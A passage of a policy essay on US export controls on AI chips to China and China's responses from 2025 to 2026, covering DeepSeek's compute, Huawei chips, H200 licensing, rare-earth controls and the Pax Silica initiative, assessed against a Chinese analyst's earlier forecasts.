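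Figures for the Chinese market alone look far better for Huawei. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2020, while Nvidia's share of the market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent. These numbers are compatible with Epoch AI's because a country can supply more of its own needs and still have too few chips, especially when a foreign government has kept the best alternatives off the market.

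Estimates of China's share of world compute, the total processing power available for AI, depend on what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, based on customs data, is that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about an eighth, including smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. ChinaTalk's figure is probably the most relevant to what Chinese developers can do, and the 5 percent figure to what Chinese companies securely possess.

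### Strong models on scarce chips

Chinese models are not years behind, as they would be if compute were all that mattered. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the historian Chris Miller concluded that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality. He thought the controls might have made it harder to serve models to large numbers of users. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in early 2025.

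The most detailed account from a Chinese developer is a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions for about four hours in May 2026. It spread online in July. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published it, warns that software had transcribed and edited the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least broadly genuine. According to the transcript, DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders have. Liang attributes even the gap in talent to this shortage, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

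Reports of the same talk differ on how far behind China is. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months, with a twentieth of the compute, while DIGITIMES' *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026) gives six to 18 months. Either way, China's lag in models is much shorter than Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chips, which Epoch AI thinks is three to four years.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers have also used foreign chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that DeepSeek benefited from gaps in the controls, including chips that Nvidia sold legally under the 2022 limits. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips,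 but the run failed even with help from Huawei engineers, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. According to The Straits Times, leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and then run the finished models on more domestic ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models.

The other part is efficiency, and here there is now a good example on Chinese hardware. In 2026 the delivery company Meituan reported that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each piece of text. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was feasible with a standard rule of thumb, six calculations for each active parameter and each of the 35 trillion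 pieces of text:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

They estimate that 50,000 older Ascend chips could finish this in about 33 days, so the report is plausible. A model that used all its parameters every time would have needed 33 times as much work. LongCat is competent but weaker than the leading models. For a larger model on the scale of Kimi K3, a Chinese system that some Western commentators rank among the best, they estimate 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s.

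### Slower progress or faster self-reliance?

The case that the controls slowed China is strongest for chipmaking. Miller argues that without American pressure on the Dutch government, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and probably many more afterwards. With state money, it might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei had to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company. This can't be proven, but SMIC would very likely be further along if it had the machines. The effect on AI came later and was less direct. Liang had already complained in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

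Those who think the controls backfired argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Beijing had wanted chip self-sufficiency long before 2022, and had set up its main investment fund in 2014, but Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software. Developers who now have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find the faults and help Huawei fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has begun but that Huawei's software is still years behind. Chinese chipmakers have also attracted money. Shares in Changxin Memory rose nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

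Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* rejects this argument and holds that the acceleration "is not what it appears". The two sides are partly measuring different things, since the controls do seem to have sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers are making fewer and worse chips than Chinese developers could otherwise have bought. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design models but no longer determine whether they can build them. Li expected a similar result from a pacing policy, with China facing higher costs but continuing to progress.

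Li was therefore right that the contest would be long. "Stalemate" describes the models reasonably well, since Chinese developers have kept within months of the American leaders for several years. It is a poor description of the hardware, because China's share of the world's compute has been falling and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's on-paper lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The essay and the tightening of controls in 2024 and 2025 also show little sign that Washington had accepted a stalemate.

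Li thought a stalemate would give Beijing more choices, allowing it to spread its resources more evenly across the fields in which it competes with the United States and to pursue more ambitious, longer-term aims. One later decision supports this. In January 2026, just after Washington first cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, Beijing told its customs agents to block the chip. It could hardly have considered doing so in 2022, when Nvidia sold almost every AI chip in the country. The decision hurt Chinese developers, who still had too few chips.

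## 2025 and 2026: from withholding chips to organising a supply network without China

Li took up American technology policy again in January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration. On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration had added some 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory, and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and design software. It had also expanded the foreign direct product rule. According to a Global Times editorial from that week, a single chip made with American technology could now bring a whole foreign product under US control if the buyer was on the list.

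The editorial, which is hostile to the package, reports that officials had most of the text ready by the middle of 2024 and then spent months arguing over it with allied governments and chip companies. It counts Japan and the Netherlands among the places affected, but BIS exempted equipment exported from those two countries, which had controls of their own. Four Chinese trade associations responded the day after the package was announced, calling American chips no longer safe or reliable and urging companies to think carefully before buying them.

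### Li's forecasts for Trump's second term

Li (2025), in *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0*, was mostly gloomy. Li thought Trump might widen export controls and press Japan and the Netherlands to hold back more chipmaking equipment and materials, and that Congress might pass harsher laws. Li also expected a campaign against Chinese products in other countries, like the first Trump administration's Clean Network plan, which tried to keep Chinese technology out of 5G networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. Li saw some hope in Trump's interest in immediate gains and in the technology figures around him, such as Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, who might make policy more rational.

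Li gave Biden particular credit for a channel that the two governments had set up in August 2023 to exchange information about export controls. Li thought it had slowed the loss of trust. That may be so, but the channel let Washington explain its controls without negotiating over them, and it did not stop the December package.

The article doesn't mention Nvidia or AI chips, which became the main subject of dispute within three months.

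### Easing, at a price

Washington issued several controls in 2025 and then relaxed them:

| Control | Issued | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | January 2025 | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026 |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | Washington agreed in July 2025 to grant licences |
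| Halt to chip design software for China | Late May 2025 | After talks in London in June 2025 |
| Extension of the Entity List to affiliates | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025, currently until 10 January 2027 |

Triolo explains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026) that US officials had realised the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, was ideal for running finished models. In April 2025 they told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence it was unlikely to get. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and within days Nvidia announced that licences were coming. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China. In Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* (2025), Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor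 who advises China's commerce ministry, calls this an export tax that Chinese buyers would end up paying.

The H200 was a bigger concession, because it matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory. Trump said in late 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but before they can go to China they must be tested in the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed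 up approvals.

By then Beijing was the more reluctant party. Cui dates the change to July and August 2025, when officials who had hoped for looser controls began to worry more about the security of American chips and about protecting Chinese chipmakers. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai adds that the stop in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the payments could look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain.

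The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. In November Nvidia said it had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each. The quarter's sales can't account for all the chips in Hong Kong, since that would make them 4,000 dollars apiece. But if the number is even roughly right, Beijing was keeping out a lot of computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's entire output for 2026 at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s:

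600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 0.68

Li was right that Trump's pragmatism would bring some easing. The role of the advisers is less clear. Huang, whose company was selling the chips, had the best-documented influence on the H200 decision, which AsiaOne reports followed months of his lobbying. Li had hoped for a technology industry that benefited both countries, but Trump's offer was closer to charging a fee for access to the chips, and Beijing mostly declined it.

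### Congress and the allies

Li had worried that Trump's team would join forces with the hawks in Congress, but on chips the hawks often tried to stop him. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, and a group of five senators objected to the H20 licences. Moolenaar then proposed a "rolling technical threshold", which would allow American companies to sell chips to China that are slightly better than the best Chinese ones, while keeping China's total computing power below 10 percent of America's. The aim would be to take customers away from Huawei. The proposal resembles Li's pacing challenge in that China's progress would still set the pace of American policy, but each Chinese advance would raise the limit on what Nvidia could sell.

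Li's warning about legislation was more accurate for measures other than chip controls. The article lists three measures that Congress had recently left out of its main bills, including restrictions on Chinese companies in American drug research and on American investment in Chinese technology. Versions of those two became law in the annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025.

The forecast about Japan and the Netherlands is harder to judge. The Dutch government extended its controls to more measuring and inspection machines in April 2025, but it had announced the change before Trump took office. By May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on critical chipmaking equipment with American ones. So the pressure Li expected came, at least from Congress, but the bill also suggests that the allies had not given Washington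 everything it wanted.

### Affiliates, rare earths and a truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 25 percent, the business needs the same licences as its owners, even if it isn't listed itself. The rule dealt with an old weakness of listing companies by name. Cui counts just over 1,100 Chinese entities under US controls before the rule, and The Wire China put the number of companies it added at more than 20,000.

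China replied on 9 October with new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and missiles. They had their own 50 percent rule and reached some goods made outside China. American officials said the move came "out of the blue", but Cui says Beijing had given repeated warnings and Washington had taken about 20 restrictive steps since talks in Madrid in mid-September. Li had written in January that poor communication could lead to unforeseen crises, and this dispute is a good example.

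A truce followed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. When the year ended, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) added only two months. China did the same for its suspended controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

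### Pursuing Chinese companies abroad

Li's forecast about foreign markets came true in a way the article hadn't described. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence, so anyone using them was handling illegal goods. After Chinese protests BIS reworded its press release to refer to "risks", but Cui notes that the guidance stayed the same.

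Wang Ning (2025), a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's institute, wrote that Washington had tried to stop China from getting chips and was now also trying to stop Chinese chipmakers from finding customers. In Wang's account, Huawei would lose both sales and users who could help it improve its chips.

In November 2026 BIS turned to a way around the chip controls that Chinese companies had used for years, renting American chips in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, sellers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure:

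12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That limit is low for an AI company. DeepSeek's founder has reportedly said it has the equivalent of about 20,000 such chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

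### Li on Pax Silica

In November 2025, Li argued in *How Trump Is Draining America’s Scientific Vitality* that funding cuts and limits on foreign students were weakening American science. The article does not cover chip controls. Three months later, Li described an American policy that was becoming more ambitious.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. It aims to build a "coalition of trusted partners" to compete with China on AI supply chains (Atlantic Council, *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, 2026). Li (2026) wrote about the initiative just after India joined, in *美式“硅和平”的明牌与暗棋* ("The open and hidden moves of America's 'Pax Silica'"), published in a Global Times roundtable.

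Li places Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy in a "restriction paradigm", which relied on export controls, the Entity List and tough enforcement to deny China particular technologies. Li sees Pax Silica as closer to a "competition paradigm", in which Washington and its partners would organise everything AI needs, including minerals, energy, factories, data centres, transport, finance and technical standards, into a system that favours American technology. In Li's view, the United States had concluded that being best at making chips was no longer enough and that it also had to arrange the supplies, money and rules around them. Li thinks the choice of members reflects this. The first partners were countries that Washington trusted and whose industries fitted together, and the United States then turned to India and Taiwan for manufacturing capacity and engineers.

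Li describes the result as three concentric circles. Chip 4 is the innermost and would keep control of the most sensitive manufacturing and tools. Pax Silica surrounds it and gives governments common rules and a political justification for buying from "trusted" suppliers. In the outermost circle, overseas versions of Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI, would turn the plan into AI industrial parks in partner countries.

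Export controls remain the basis of the arrangement but are now more flexible. Li calls them "policy building blocks" that Washington can put together or take apart at any time, and expects Pax Silica's members to gradually adopt them in their laws and business practices.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, described American aims in similar terms at the Hudson Institute, saying that "we have to ensure American-led systems are the global default". Other Chinese analysts hold much the same view. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a move from restricting China's access to technology towards contesting control of the global AI ecosystem.

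"Building blocks" is a good description of the controls in the table above, but Li overstates how deliberately Washington designed them. Li says the new model would let the United States fully control the pace and cost of its AI industry. Yet Washington lifted several restrictions at the London talks because China had agreed to approve rare earth exports, and it suspended the affiliates rule after China threatened to restrict more of those exports. Cui thinks London was probably the first time the United States had made any concession on export controls in talks with China. Before that, it had always said that the controls were a national security matter and not negotiable.

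Li doesn't mention China's rare earth controls, which are a large part of the reason for Pax Silica. Triolo, who is critical of American policy, lists the initiative among several American efforts to find other sources of critical minerals after Beijing began requiring licences in April 2025. Pax Silica is therefore partly defensive, because its members are trying to avoid being cut off by China, much as China is trying to avoid being cut off by the United States.

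### What Pax Silica has done so far

Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (2026), Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean considers Pax Silica well placed but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The most substantial agreement so far is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it sets up five working groups and defines which technologies and infrastructure the signatories should protect. It creates no trade restrictions or treaty obligations, and only ten countries signed it. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine that joined the United States: Britain, Australia,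 India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, which matters for Li's circles. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and belongs to the proposed Chip 4. The Netherlands was already a member of Pax Silica but was never part of Chip 4, so Li's inner circle lacks the home of ASML, which makes the industry's most important tool.

Money is also short. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed $250 million fund, a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, and open questions about who will pay and who will supervise. The fund would cover a little over 1 percent of the cost of one $20 billion chip factory. Private investors could add much more, but the industrial parks in Li's outer circle also need local consent. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned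 Pax Silica hub, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026).

Singapore's position shows how restriction and partnership can conflict. On the day it signed the declaration, BIS released the rule requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around existing restrictions, and Washington has reason to worry about chips and computing power reaching China through third countries. But it is treating Singapore as a suspect even though the country has joined a trusted network. So far Washington has relied on its own rules to control what happens in partner countries, and there is little sign that members are adopting American controls through Pax Silica, as Li expects them to.

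### Avoiding being "choked" and "priced"

Li thinks China still needs breakthroughs in single technologies, but that wider cooperation abroad matters more. Li advises China to gain more say over technical standards and AI governance, and to find partners for every stage of its supply chains overseas. China would then avoid being "choked", or losing access to something it needs, and being "priced", by which Li means having to compete at higher cost inside rules and technology that others control.

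The H200 terms are a good example of being priced, though not one Li uses. China could buy the chips only with a 25 percent tariff and an inspection in the United States. Refusing them protected Chinese chipmakers but left Chinese AI companies short of computing power, so either choice hurt China in some way.

In 2022 Li had advised China to keep the cost of self-reliance down, fill its most important gaps and move up the existing global supply chain. That advice assumed that a single global chain would survive. By 2026 Li was advising China to help build networks and standards of its own. Li had also become more cautious about predicting American failure. Li called Chip 4 wishful thinking in the 2022 article but never says in the 2026 essay that Pax Silica will fail. Liu Weidong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wrote for the same roundtable, expects the American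 effort to backfire. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise warns Washington that excluding China will only raise costs and slow innovation.

The new advice makes sense while Washington is recruiting partners, but it will be hard to follow with chips, because Huawei can't meet demand at home and so has few to offer abroad. Chinese AI models are a better prospect, since developers anywhere can download many of them and run them on whatever chips they have. Cai argues that American pressure on these models could help turn the contest into one over a global open-source ecosystem, the outcome Cai believes Washington fears most. China's controls on rare earths work against the advice, because although they won concessions from Washington, they also gave other countries a reason to look for suppliers outside China.
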